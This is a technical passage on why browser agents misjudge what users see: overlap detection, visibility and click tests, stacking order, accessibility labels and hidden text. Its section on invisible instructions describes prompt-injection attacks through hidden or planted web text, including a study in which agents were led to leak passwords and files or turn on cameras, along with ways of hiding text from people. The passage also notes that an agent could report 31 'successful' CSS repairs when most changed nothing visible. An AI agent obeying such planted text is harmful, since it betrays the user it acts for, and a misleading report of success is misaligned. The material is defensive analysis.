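Content hidden by overflow rules causes the opposite error. Walsh and colleagues describe a block of navigation links on the site PDFescape that sticks out of its container in a narrow window. The container has `overflow: hidden`, so users can't see or click the links. Because of this setting, Viser and Verve both wrongly classified another report from the same site as non-observable. The browser had already cut off the content, so making it transparent did not change the screenshots. A person who had seen the wider page would know that something was missing.

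Whether an overlap is visible can also depend on the width of the window. In one example from the 2019 study, a row of ovals looks normal at 966 pixels. At 934 pixels, two boxes overlap but nothing looks wrong. At 933 pixels, an oval drops to the next line and partly covers the content above it. Viser's agreement with people fell from 87.2% at the narrowest width in each report to 82.9% in the middle of the range and 77.8% at the widest. Many of the extra disagreements arose because the human judges had given one verdict for the whole range when some faults were visible only at its narrow end, not because Viser was wrong.

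Checking several widths makes an invisible overlap easier to spot. Verve's online results include a collision reported at widths from 770 to 934 pixels, which the program classified as non-observable. The page has screenshots at the narrowest, middle and widest points of that range, plus one just outside each end.

Verve took about 4 seconds per report on average, not counting the time to load the page and resize the window. It spent much of that time waiting, pausing for 200 milliseconds whenever it changed an element's opacity, scrolled or resized the window. Without the pauses, the average fell to 2.24 seconds, but three verdicts changed because Verve sometimes took a picture before an element was fully transparent or measured one that was still moving.

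### If an agent fixed all 31 collisions

Suppose an agent ran ReDeCheck on the first 20 pages and edited the CSS until all 31 collisions were gone. By the human verdicts, 7 of those repairs would fix something a user could see. The other 24, or 77%, would at best make no visible difference and at worst spoil a layout that looked fine, for example by pushing two icons apart to separate their transparent padding. The agent could still report 31 successful repairs, since the boxes would no longer overlap.

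Verve would have reduced the list of 31 collisions to 9, including the 7 visible ones and 2 that people had judged invisible. It averages 5.25 seconds per collision, so it would check all 31 in less than three minutes. If one CSS edit in ten damaged something visible, the agent would cause about three new faults by editing all 31 and about one by editing only the 9.

The agent should still keep a record of the other 22. Althomali (2022) points out in *Automated Classification and Repair of Presentation Failures in Responsive Web Pages* that a simple change of colour can make a non-observable overlap visible. For instance, the overlap would show if a designer gave the padding around the icons a grey background. A false positive would stay harmless after the same change, because its boxes do not overlap.

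### How far these figures apply

The 190 collision and protrusion reports came from only 31 pages, since nine of the new pages produced none. The researchers used Firefox 46, a version from 2016, and downloaded the first set of pages around the start of 2017. Websites and the CSS features used to lay them out have changed since then. The research group that built the tools also judged the reports by hand, and Althomali alone classified those from the new pages.

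The count includes only overlaps that ReDeCheck reported. The tool leaves out overlaps that are present at every width, and Walsh and colleagues did not measure how many real faults it missed. An agent that compares every pair of boxes at a single width would also find many deliberate overlaps. Some would be visible and harmless, such as a caption on a photograph, and others would be invisible, such as an empty wrapper over a menu. The invisible share of the agent's overlaps could therefore be higher or lower than the 79% found for collisions.

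The 2019 and 2021 counts appear to be the most recent of their kind, although programs still use box overlaps to find faults. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026), a study of AI-generated pages, introduces XCompat, a tool that looks for collapsed layouts partly by computing overlaps between elements in the rendered DOM. Transparent padding could cause the same kind of error in that check.

Geometry can work very well when position alone is enough to identify a defect. In *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, Yadav (2026) tested a detector for pages in scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew, whose layout should mirror that of a left-to-right page. One check measures each block's distance from the edge where its text would start, in both the left-to-right and right-to-left layouts, and reports any difference of more than 2 pixels. Together, the detector's checks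 found 13 of 14 real bugs and raised no false alarms on 43 correctly built components.

*ScreenProof* (2026) uses the DOM differently, to train a model to find faults in screenshots. A program changes one element at a time in a clean page's code and records that element's bounding box, so the researchers know where the fault is. The model has to find it from the screenshot alone. About 42% of the training examples contain no fault, so the model also has to learn when to report nothing.

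## Why tests for visible and clickable elements give wrong answers

Comparing screenshots with and without an element, as Verve does, takes seconds. Most browser tools use a faster test based on the element's size, style or position. Several of these tests have "visible" or "displayed" in their names, but each defines the word differently, and none checks whether a person can see the element.

### What each test checks

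Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines an element as visible if its bounding box isn't empty and its style isn't `visibility: hidden`. By this definition, a completely transparent button is visible, and so is one three screens down. The *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* in Puppeteer, another browser automation toolkit, uses almost the same rule. But Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size*, which covers Chrome's accessibility data, treats an element with zero opacity as invisible. An agent that uses both Playwright and Chrome's accessibility data could therefore get opposite answers about the same transparent button.

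Before a click, Playwright also checks that the element is enabled, has kept the same bounding box for two animation frames, and would receive the click at the chosen point. It runs fewer checks for other actions. The `fill()` command, which enters text in a form field, doesn't check whether another element covers the field, so an agent can fill in a field that is entirely under a banner.

WebDriver, W3C's standard for controlling a browser from another program, has no official visibility test. In the 2018 version, W3C recommends a function from the Selenium testing project but calls it a "simplified approximation". According to The Automated Tester's *How Selenium Works*, the function checks whether the page could scroll to the element, rejects elements with no size or zero opacity, and then traverses the DOM. WebKit's partial version also checks for content hidden by overflow rules.

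WebDriver does have an official rule for clicks:

1. Scroll the element into view if necessary.
2. Take the first rectangle from `getClientRects()`, crop it to the viewport and find its centre.
3. List the elements that could receive a click at that point, starting with the top one.
4. If the top one is neither the target nor inside the target, return the error "element click intercepted".

An element counts as "in view" if it is anywhere in that list, and as "obscured" if something else is at the top. The "Add to basket" button under the shop's cookie banner therefore counts as both in view and obscured.

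A newer method, `checkVisibility()`, has worked in all the major browsers since March 2024, according to WebDX's *checkVisibility()*. W3C describes it as a set of simple checks for whether an element is "potentially" visible. By default, it rejects only elements that have no box in the layout, for example because of `display: none`, and those inside an element with `content-visibility: hidden`. An element with `visibility: hidden` passes unless the caller turns on an extra check. Another optional check rejects elements with an opacity of zero, but an element with an opacity of 0.01 still passes.

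Cypress' *Interacting with Elements* explains that version 16 of the testing tool bases its default visibility test on `checkVisibility()` and also checks for zero size. The previous version used its own method, so upgrading Cypress could change the result for an unchanged page.

The `elementFromPoint()` method runs a hit test at given coordinates and returns the element that would receive a click there, or nothing if the point is outside the viewport. A related method, `elementsFromPoint()`, returns the whole stack of elements at that point.

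IntersectionObserver notifies a script when an element enters or leaves the viewport. Websites often use it to load pictures as the user scrolls. It accounts for clipping by parent elements, but the first version can't detect whether the element is covered or transparent. W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2021) excludes pixel-accurate information from its goals, partly because some browsers can't easily obtain it.

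The second version of Intersection Observer adds a stricter result called `isVisible`. According to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*, the browser may return "true" only if it can guarantee that nothing covers the element and no visual effect alters it. It may return "false" for a perfectly visible element, and an opacity of 0.99, a barely noticeable filter or a slight rotation is enough to cause this. The check also takes a lot of computation, so the browser reports changes at most once every 100 milliseconds. WebDX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

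### Six cases that defeat the tests

The table shows whether an element would pass each test in six situations. We assume that the parent clips the whole element, that the banner is opaque and covers the whole element, and that the transparent layer has zero opacity but still receives clicks.

| Test | Zero opacity | Text in background colour | Below the viewport | Clipped by parent | Under a banner | Under a transparent layer |
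|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright: visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WebDriver: displayed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| WebDriver: clickable | Yes | Yes | After scrolling | After scrolling | No | No |
| `checkVisibility()`, default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `elementFromPoint()` | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| IntersectionObserver, version 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
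| IntersectionObserver, version 2 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Can a user see it now?** | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Playwright's visibility rule and the default `checkVisibility()` accept the element in all six cases, although a user could see it in only one. Every test accepts text in the background colour because none of them checks colour. That includes the second version of IntersectionObserver, whose guarantee covers only the effects on its list.

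A WebDriver click can change what is on the screen. In the carousel described earlier, `overflow: hidden` prevents the user from scrolling to the second picture, but a program can still scroll the frame. A WebDriver click on that picture would usually scroll it into view first and then succeed, even though the user couldn't see the picture before the click.

The last column depends on how the developer made the layer transparent. A standard test in Mozilla's source code requires the second version of IntersectionObserver to ignore a covering element with zero opacity. An empty layer at full opacity with no background looks the same to a user, but the browser may treat it as covering the element beneath because it compares rectangles instead of checking every pixel.

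### How z-index 9999 can lose to 2

A program that compares the `z-index` values of two elements to find out which one is on top will often get the wrong answer. Browsers sort elements within groups called stacking contexts and paint each group as a unit, so an element can be covered by one with a lower `z-index` in another group.

Suppose the shop adds a sale notice and a menu bar:

```html
<main><p id="sale">Sale ends today</p></main>
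<header>Menu</header>
```

```css
main   { position: relative; z-index: 1; }
#sale  { position: absolute; top: 0; z-index: 9999; }
header { position: fixed; top: 0; width: 100%; height: 60px;
         background: white; z-index: 2; }
```

The notice and the menu bar are both at the top of the window. The browser decides which is in front as follows:

1. The `z-index` values on `main` and `header` make each of them a stacking context. Both belong to the stacking context of the page as a whole.
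2. The notice belongs to the context of `main`, so its 9999 counts only against other elements inside `main`.
3. At the level of the page, the browser compares `main` with `header`. Since 1 is less than 2, it paints `main` first, including the notice.
4. It then paints `header`, whose white background covers the notice.

If the developer removes `z-index: 1`, `main` no longer forms a stacking context. Chromium's notes on painting explain that the parent context then orders the elements inside `main`. The browser now compares the notice's 9999 with the menu bar's 2 and draws the notice in front.

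Other CSS properties create stacking contexts, including transforms, blend modes and any opacity below 1. If the developer later sets the opacity of `main` to 0.99, the notice goes behind the menu bar again, even though no `z-index` has changed.

Servo, an open-source browser engine, follows the CSS standard in *paint traversal.rs* by painting elements with a negative `z-index` early, starting with the most negative. It paints ordinary text and pictures in the same stacking context later, so they can cover those elements.

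Some elements are outside this system. When a page opens a modal dialog, a box the user must deal with before continuing, the browser puts it in a "top layer" above all other content, as Chrome for Developers' *Top layer support in Chrome DevTools* describes. No `z-index` can put an ordinary element in front of it.

To work out the stacking order, a program has to examine the styles of each element and its ancestors. A hit test is much easier because the browser has already computed that order.

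### Who receives the click

A hit test accounts for stacking order, but it finds the element that would receive a click, which may not be the one on top. W3C gives the example of an element whose CSS property `pointer-events` is set to `none`, which stays on the screen but is ignored by the hit test.

Suppose the shop runs out of stock and covers the "Add to basket" button with an opaque "Sold out" picture that has `pointer-events: none`. A user sees only "Sold out". But `elementFromPoint()` returns the button when given a point where the picture covers it, and a click there goes through the picture and presses the button. An agent relying on this hit test would conclude that the button was available.

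The opposite error occurs when a transparent element receives clicks. In an example from web.dev, a dishonest publisher places a transparent advertisement over a cat video. When the user clicks to play the video, the click goes to the advertisement, and the publisher gets paid. A hit test would correctly identify the advertisement as the target, but the user can't see it.

An agent's own window can also intercept its clicks. Shao and colleagues describe UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that operates a whole computer, trying to send a greeting in WhatsApp while its small, transparent status window sat on top of the desktop. The agent typed the message, and the screenshot showed the send button in the right place, but the click landed on the status window and the message was never sent.

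WebDriver's error message can be misleading when the target has `pointer-events: none`. The hit test skips the target and finds its parent, so WebDriver returns "element click intercepted" even if nothing covers the target. An agent that took the error literally might search for a banner to close.

Browsers can also disagree, because W3C's draft leaves the details of hit testing undefined. A Mozilla bug report on Firefox gives two examples, text inside a button and a table row, that seemed visible but were missing from the list that `elementsFromPoint()` returned. WebDriver clicks on them failed, although Firefox's older click command had worked.

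A hit test is still the right check before a click, because the agent needs to know where the click will go.

### When a banner covers only the middle

Before a click, WebDriver and Playwright each check a single point, normally the element's centre. If something covers that point, the check fails even when most of the element is exposed.

Suppose a button runs from x=100 to x=400 and from y=400 to y=460, and a banner covers its full height from x=150 to x=350. This leaves a strip 50 pixels wide uncovered at each end. The button's centre, at (250,430), is under the banner, so a centre-point test finds that the banner blocks the button, even though a third of the button is uncovered.

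A program could instead divide the button into five columns, each 60 pixels wide, and run a hit test in the middle of each:

| Point | Element that receives the click |
|---|---|
| (130,430) | Button |
| (190,430) | Banner |
| (250,430) | Banner |
| (310,430) | Banner |
| (370,430) | Button |

The agent can click at (130,430) or (370,430). Finding these points takes five hit tests instead of one, but the tests are quick compared with a call to a language model.

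Sampling can still miss a narrow gap. If the banner covered everything except the outer 20 pixels at each end, all five sample points would be under it. More points would help, but the program could also subtract the banner's bounding box from the button's, which leaves a strip from x=100 to x=120. It should then run a hit test at the middle of the strip, x=110, since the banner's bounding box may not match the area where the banner receives clicks.

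Shao and colleagues found that LaVague, an open-source web agent, rejected a widget because something covered its centre, although other parts of it were exposed and clickable. They class this as a target grounding error, and found such errors in 15 of the 40 agents they studied, including 5 of the 16 web agents. These counts don't show how common the centre-point problem is, because they also include rounding errors in coordinates and confusion between similar icons.

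A centre-point test makes more sense in software testing than for a web agent. People tend to click near the middle of a button, so a tester would want to know if a banner covered that spot. A test that accepted a usable strip at the edge could miss this fault. An agent trying to complete a purchase only needs to click the button, so the exposed strip may be good enough.

But a button can have a clickable point even when the user can't tell what the button is for. If the label is 120 pixels wide and centred, it runs from x=190 to x=310, entirely under the banner, so the user sees two blank strips of colour. An agent that reads "Add to basket" in the DOM and finds a clickable point could wrongly report that the user can see an "Add to basket" button.

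The second version of IntersectionObserver would return "false" for this button, but it would also return "false" if the banner covered only one corner and left the label readable. An agent would have to look at the pixels where the label should be to find out whether it is visible.

### Filtering covered elements by paint order

Some agents try to remove covered elements before the language model reads the page. Browser Use has an option for this, `paint_order_filtering`, which is on by default. Chrome's debugging interface can supply the elements' bounding boxes and paint order, so a filter doesn't have to work out the stacking contexts itself.

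A basic filter of this kind would work backwards from the element painted last:

1. Keep a record of the area covered by the elements examined so far.
2. If the next element's bounding box is entirely inside that area, remove the element from the list.
3. Otherwise, keep the element. If it seems to be opaque, add its box to the covered area.

On the shop's original page, the filter would reach the cookie banner before "Add to basket". It would then remove the button, because the button's box is entirely inside the banner's. This would correct an error found in the DOM, the accessibility tree and the bounding boxes.

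The filter still relies on rectangles, so it can remove things that a user can see. Suppose a round chat button is 100 pixels across, and a 14-pixel help icon sits in an empty corner of its bounding box. The circle doesn't touch the icon, but a basic filter would remove the icon because it is entirely inside the button's box.

Deciding which elements are opaque is also difficult. If the filter counted every element as a cover, it would remove a whole menu behind an empty wrapper across the top of the window. Counting only elements with a solid background colour would avoid this, but the filter would then miss a banner whose background is a picture or gradient, and keep the button underneath.

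A filter that removes covered elements also needs an exception for an element's own contents. Developers often fill a button with a coloured label placed inside it. The browser paints the label after the button, so the label's box completely covers the button's box. Without the exception, the filter will remove a working button.

Partial covering causes the opposite error. In the example where a banner covers the middle of a button, the basic filter keeps the button because its ends are exposed. This lets the agent click the button, but the language model also receives the hidden label as if it were readable. A filter that removed any element that was at least half covered would drop this button, along with others whose labels were still visible.

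Even correctly removing a covered element from an agent's list can mislead the agent. If a cookie banner covers the "Add to basket" button and the button is left off the list, the agent might conclude that the shop doesn't sell the product. Keeping the button in the list, with a note that the banner covers it, would show the agent that it needs to close the banner first.

shaun0927's proposal for OpenChrome, another browser tool for agents, would both add better descriptions of the elements an agent can act on and make the removal of covered elements optional (*feat(dom): enhanced actionable-element annotations and safe occlusion filtering (browser-use adoption G3)*). The aim is to reduce wrong clicks and repeated attempts.

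## Text that only the agent reads, and text that only the user sees

An element can pass every visibility test and still mislead an agent, because its text in the page's structure may differ from the text on the screen. Developers write some text only for screen readers, and browsers draw some text that a script on the page cannot read.

### How the browser names a button

In the accessibility tree, the text that identifies an element is its accessible name. Several parts of the HTML can supply this name, and the browser uses the first one that contains any text. For a button, it normally looks in this order:

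1. other elements that the button refers to with the attribute `aria-labelledby`
2. the button's own `aria-label`
3. a `<label>` element attached to the button
4. the text inside the button
5. the button's `title`, which usually appears as a tooltip

The first two belong to Accessible Rich Internet Applications (ARIA), a set of HTML attributes that W3C created for assistive technology. They are useful when a page uses a picture instead of text. If a close button contains only a drawing of a cross, `aria-label="Close"` gives a screen reader text to announce and an agent text to read.

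But `aria-label` also takes priority over visible text. Suppose the shop sells out of trowels, and a script changes the words on the button without changing its label:

```html
<button aria-label="Add to basket">Email me when it's back</button>
```

A sighted user reads "Email me when it's back". In a list of roles and names from the accessibility tree, the same button is:

```text
- button "Add to basket"
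```

The DOM contains both texts, so an agent could notice the conflict by reading the HTML, but not from the list alone.

The visible words may still be in the accessibility tree, one level down. On the mailing list of WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, Steve Green described a button with the label "foo" that contained a heading, "bar". Chrome's accessibility tree named the button "foo" but also listed the heading and its text. The screen reader NVDA announced "button foo", while another, JAWS, announced "heading level three button bar". Agents could differ in the same way, depending on whether their tools pass on an element's contents or only its name.

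Such conflicts occur in real products. Mergify's *ARIA labels are dead weight*, a post on a software company's engineering blog, describes a button that reads "See scheduled freeze reference" but has the accessible name "Learn more". People who control a computer by voice say the words they see, but the software looks for those words in the accessible name, so it cannot find this button. The "Label in Name" rule in W3C's accessibility guidelines prohibits this mismatch by requiring the accessible name to contain the visible text. Mergify's own dashboard also had sorting arrows labelled "arrow-up" and "arrow-down". Those labels match the picture, but a screen reader user or an agent can't tell from them that the arrows sort a table.

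An element's identifier in the HTML can also conflict with its visible text. Kang and colleagues built a quiz whose answer buttons had identifiers that did not match the answers on the screen, to test whether agents would follow the identifiers or the visible text.

### Text in the structure but not on the screen

The table shows where an agent would find six kinds of text that a user does not see.

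| Text | In the DOM? | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Written only for screen readers | Yes | Yes |
| Cut short on screen with an ellipsis | Yes, in full | Yes, in full |
| In a menu collapsed with `display: none` | Yes | No |
| In a menu collapsed to zero height | Yes | Usually |
| In an unused template | In the page's HTML, but outside the main tree | No |
| In a phone version hidden with `display: none` | Yes | No |

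Text for screen readers usually adds context that sighted users get from the layout. A shop might have ten links that all read "Details", each next to a different product. The developer can add hidden words to each link, such as "of the steel trowel", and use CSS to shrink them to a single pixel. Using `display: none` instead would hide the words from screen readers too. The hidden words help an agent choose the right link, but they cause trouble if the agent has to describe or proofread the page, because it may quote text that the user can't see.

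Shortened text is easy to overlook because the browser does the shortening. If a column is too narrow for "Steel trowel, left-handed", CSS can make the browser display "Steel trowel, l…" while the full name stays in the DOM. An agent that reads the full name might tell the user to pick the left-handed trowel from a list where the left-handed and large trowels look the same.

Whether an agent reads the links in a collapsed menu depends on how the developer collapsed it. A menu with zero height and `overflow: hidden` takes up no space on the screen, but its links can still have normal bounding boxes and accessible names. The button that opens the menu may have a state that marks it as collapsed, and an agent could use that state to work out that it should open the menu first. But the developer often has to set the state by hand, so it can be missing or wrong.

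A template is a piece of HTML that the browser stores but does not draw until a script copies it into the page. A checkout page might have a template for the message "Your card was declined". If an agent's tool sends the page's HTML to a language model, the HTML includes that message even before the customer has entered a card number. A model that overlooked the `<template>` tag could report a failed payment. Many sites instead keep error messages in ordinary elements with `display: none`, which creates the same risk for an agent reading the DOM but not for one reading the accessibility tree.

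Sites that support both phones and desktops sometimes include two versions of a menu and use CSS to hide one. On a desktop screen, an agent that searches the DOM for the first "Log in" link may find the hidden phone version. Clicking it fails because the link has no position on the page, and the agent may conclude that logging in is impossible, even though the visible link could be a few lines further down in the HTML.

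The DOM property a tool reads also affects how much hidden text it collects. `textContent` returns all the text inside an element, visible or not. `innerText` leaves out text hidden by `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, so it omits the hidden error messages and the duplicate menu. But it keeps the one-pixel text for screen readers, transparent text and text that matches the background colour.

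### Text on the screen but missing from the structure

The opposite errors are harder to fix by filtering, because the agent never receives the text.

| Text on the screen | What a script finds in the DOM | What the accessibility tree contains |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn on a canvas | Nothing, or the developer's substitute text | The same |
| Part of an image | The developer's description, if there is one | The same |
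| Added by CSS | Nothing | The text |
| Drawn with a remapped font | Different characters | Different characters |
| In a closed shadow root | Nothing | The text |
| In a frame from another site | The frame, but not its contents | The text, though a tool may have to request it separately |

Developers can put substitute text inside a canvas, an element that scripts draw on. Browsers include this text in the DOM and the accessibility tree but don't display it, and nothing checks that it matches the drawing. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*, a marketing trade article, cites canvas apps as one reason some agents use screenshots alongside the accessibility tree.

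Images are a more common problem. If the words "20% off until Sunday" are part of a banner image, an agent reading the page structure gets only the alternative text, a description that the developer is supposed to supply. *The WebAIM Million* (WebAIM, 2025), a survey of a million home pages, found an average of 58.6 images per page, about 11 of which had no alternative text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had text of doubtful value, such as "image", a file name or a repeat of nearby words. With alternative text like this, or none, an agent could detect the banner but would not learn about the sale.

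This may affect what agents buy. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how agents respond to online ads, cites earlier findings that agents choosing between offers preferred clearly marked facts, such as price or location, to visual or emotional cues. A discount inside a picture would not be a clearly marked fact for an agent that reads only text.

Text added by CSS can change the meaning of the text around it. Suppose a shop's HTML lists two prices, £30 and £24, and a style rule puts "Was" in front of the first. The user sees "Was £30 £24". The accessibility tree can include "Was", but a script that reads the DOM with `textContent` or `innerText` gets only the two prices, with nothing to show which one applies.

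Remapped fonts make the text in both trees differ from what the user sees. A font file links each character code to a shape, and a site can supply a font with the links rearranged. If the font draws the shape of a 7 for the code that normally means 3, the DOM contains "£13" while the user sees "£17". Some sites do this to stop programs from copying their data. Icon fonts cause a similar but harmless mismatch by drawing a whole word as a picture. For example, the DOM contains "shopping_cart", and the user sees a small trolley. An agent can often work out what the word means, but it would be wrong to report that the word appears on the page.

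A shadow root is a separate tree attached to an element, which developers use to keep a component's internal elements apart from the rest of the page. If the developer marks it as closed, scripts elsewhere on the page cannot access its contents, though the browser still displays them and includes them in the accessibility tree. An agent that reads pages by running a script could miss all the text in a date picker that sighted users and screen reader users can operate. An agent that uses Chrome's debugging interface can read closed shadow roots.

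Frames are similar, but the barrier is a security rule. Browsers prevent a script on one site from reading another site's page, even if that page is in a frame on the same screen. On the shop's checkout page, a script can find the bank's payment frame and its position but can't read the words "Card number" inside it. According to WebAIM's *Web Accessibility Evaluation Guide*, its testing tool WAVE also detects frames but does not analyse their contents.

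Developers can also remove visible text from the accessibility tree with the `aria-hidden` attribute introduced in the first section. WebAIM's 2025 survey found an average of 18 such attributes per home page, more than three times as many as in 2020. Many are probably on decorative icons, where they do no harm.

### How often labels are missing, and what a wrong one does

Every year, WebAIM runs WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites after scripts and styles have taken effect. In the 2025 survey, 34.2% of form fields had no proper label. The average home page had 6.3 fields, so about two per page lacked a proper label.

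Most of these figures got worse in 2026. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* gives the new average as 56.1 detected errors per page, up from 51. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, an article by a web agency, relays the 2026 figures for each type of error:

| Error | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images without alternative text | 55.5% of pages | 53.1% |
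| Form fields without labels | 48.2% | 51% |
| Links without text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Buttons without text | 29.6% | 30.6% |

In 2025, WebAIM found an average of 71.2 errors on the home pages of shopping sites, 40% more than on the average page. This matters for agents because shopping is one of the tasks people give them.

An agent can sometimes work out what a field is for without a label. The word "Email" may be printed beside the field and appear in the accessibility tree as separate text, and a language model can guess that the two belong together. Browsers also use a field's placeholder, the grey example text inside it, as its name when nothing else provides one, although WebAIM does not count a placeholder as a label. Buttons without text are harder to identify. If three icons in a row have no names, the tree contains three identical entries, and an agent has to look at the screen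 or try them one by one. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can stop agents from completing a task, just as they stop people with visual disabilities.

These surveys count missing labels but don't check whether existing labels are accurate. The shop's sold-out button would pass because it has a label. So would every field on a form if a developer had copied the same `aria-label` to all of them. WebAIM's figures don't show whether conflicts between labels and visible text are much rarer than missing labels.

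A false label can be worse for an agent than a missing one, because it gives the agent no reason to look again. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, reports a test by MERJ, a web consultancy, on a page with two buttons that had deliberately false ARIA labels. Asked to save a document, one agent clicked "Cancel" first in each of 25 runs.

If the runs were independent, 25 out of 25 implies with 95% confidence that the agent would make this mistake at least 86% of the time on that page. But the result is for only one of the several agents MERJ tested, on a page built to deceive it. The test was one of 100 that MERJ designed before moving on to live websites, and MERJ has an interest in striking examples because it is a consultancy that advises site owners on such problems. Zecchini also warns that the findings apply to particular versions, because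 the work began in November 2025 and a test that an agent failed in December might have a different result with a newer model.

The website's owner would probably never learn of such a mistake. As Zecchini points out, a person who can't save a document may complain, but an agent that clicks the wrong button doesn't file a support ticket and may look like an ordinary visitor in the site's statistics. The owner can't find the error by looking at the page either, since the buttons look normal.

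AI companies are now encouraging website owners to write more of these labels. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, quotes OpenAI's guidance, which says that its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, uses ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, and advises developers to add descriptive ones to buttons, menus and forms. Roselli warns that owners could start filling labels with whatever they think will attract agents, much as they once filled pages with keywords for search engines, and that screen reader users would have to listen to the added text.

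*W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a discussion paper from W3C's strategy team, notes that agents have gone from reading the web to interacting with it. According to Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026), Le Hegaret's paper puts accessibility for people first and warns against adapting ARIA to suit agents.

WebAIM's 2025 survey found that ARIA labels and descriptions had increased by 28% in a year, to 25 per page, but more ARIA does not necessarily mean better labels. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA may not have caused the extra errors. Still, sighted developers don't see these labels when they check their work on the screen.

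### Instructions that the user cannot see

Everything described so far can happen by accident, but someone can also deceive an agent deliberately by hiding instructions where the agent will read them and the user will not. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which text from an outside source gets a language model to do something its user did not ask for. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions to follow.

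Any kind of text listed in this section's first table could carry such an instruction, and so could ARIA labels and image descriptions. A site's owner, or anyone who has broken into the site, can put text in all of these places because they control its HTML and CSS. An advertiser may control a frame. Commenters usually can't hide their text, because most sites strip out styling, but they can still write something that an agent will read.

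*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested this last kind of attack. The researchers placed instructions in ordinary web content, such as comments and advertisements, and gave harmless tasks to four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. They worded the instructions as help with the task rather than as orders to ignore the user. They tried to cause nine kinds of harm, including leaking passwords and local files, impersonating the user and turning on the camera. Some of these were possible only with certain agents. For example, the camera attack needed an agent that ran as an extension in the user's own browser, and a site that already had permission to use the camera.

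The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, even against agents with built-in safety mechanisms. The planted text was visible, so these rates do not measure how much an attacker gains by hiding it. They suggest that attackers in mid-2025 had little need to hide text, though hiding it would prevent a user watching the agent from reading it and stepping in. The agents tested are now well over a year old, and current ones may resist better or worse.

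It is difficult to protect an agent by deleting everything the user can't see before the model reads the page, because text in the background colour passes all the tests in the previous section. Deleting hidden text would also remove useful text, including "Close" from the button with the cross, the descriptions of images, and the words that distinguish ten "Details" links from one another. An agent could keep such text to identify controls and refuse to follow instructions in it, but the model would again have to separate information from instructions.

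Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose limits on what an agent may do and more oversight by the user. These would work even if the model had been deceived. A shopping agent that has no access to local files cannot leak them, whatever it reads. The researchers acknowledge that each limit also makes the agent less useful on its own.

### What a screenshot keeps out

Agents that read only screenshots avoid much of this problem because templates, collapsed menus and false `aria-label` values do not appear in the image. Such an agent would not have seen the misleading labels in MERJ's test.

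Shapira and colleagues note that instructions in visible text can affect every type of agent, whether it reads the DOM or the screen. Instructions inside an image can also reach agents that use screenshots, though an agent that reads only the DOM would miss them. An agent that uses both the DOM and screenshots can be attacked through either. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* describes combining them as normal for modern agents, because each source on its own leaves out information about what a control is for.

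Text in an image can also be too faint for a person to notice. W3C's guidelines measure contrast by comparing the brightness of two colours on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. For very light grey letters, with a value of 245 out of 255 in each colour channel, on a white background, the calculation is:

```text
contrast = (1.00 + 0.05) / (0.91 + 0.05) ≈ 1.09
```

The guidelines require a contrast of at least 4.5 for ordinary text, and two identical colours have a contrast of 1. Most people would see a blank white area. But the screenshot contains two different pixel values, 245 and 255, which a program can easily tell apart. Whether a language model reads the letters depends on the model and on how much the agent's software shrinks or compresses the image first.

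Rejecting all low-contrast text would not be practical. WebAIM's 2025 survey found text below the guidelines' contrast thresholds on 79.1% of home pages, averaging 29.6 instances per page, and Agiledrop puts the 2026 figure at 83.9%. Nearly all of this is presumably poor design, such as grey text on a slightly lighter grey. A filter for attacks would need a much lower threshold, close to the point where people can no longer see the letters, and that point varies with the person, the screen and the text size.

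A website can also deceive an agent by sending it a different page from the one people get, and neither screenshots nor structural data can reveal this. Kang and colleagues showed that telling agents from people is feasible. In their experiment, a simple classifier used network traffic and browser behaviour to distinguish six agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. They intended it to help websites protect their content, and they mention that some sites already serve misleading content to the bots they detect. If a shop showed an agent a price of £17 and its human customers £13, the agent's screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree would all show £17. The user would find the difference only by opening the page in their own browser.

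## Outdated snapshots and server data that the page does not show

A snapshot that was accurate when an agent's tools took it can be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the shop lists a hand fork and, 60 pixels below it, a steel trowel, each with an "Add to basket" button. A user asks an agent to buy the trowel. While the agent is working, a delivery notice 60 pixels tall loads above the list, and another customer buys the last trowel.

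| Time | Event | Trowel button's distance from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The agent's tool copies the DOM and the bounding boxes | 200 pixels |
| 40 ms | The delivery notice loads and pushes the list down | 260 pixels |
| 90 ms | The tool takes a screenshot | 260 pixels |
| 150 ms | The model receives both snapshots and starts to think | 260 pixels |
| 3,000 ms | The button changes to "Email me when it's back" | 260 pixels |
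| 6,600 ms | The click lands | 260 pixels |

If the agent clicks at the bounding box's position, it adds the hand fork to the basket, because the hand fork's button is now where the trowel's was. If it clicks at the position shown in the screenshot, it presses the right button but signs the user up for an email. Taking both snapshots at 90 ms would have kept the agent from choosing the hand fork, but it would still have signed the user up for the email.

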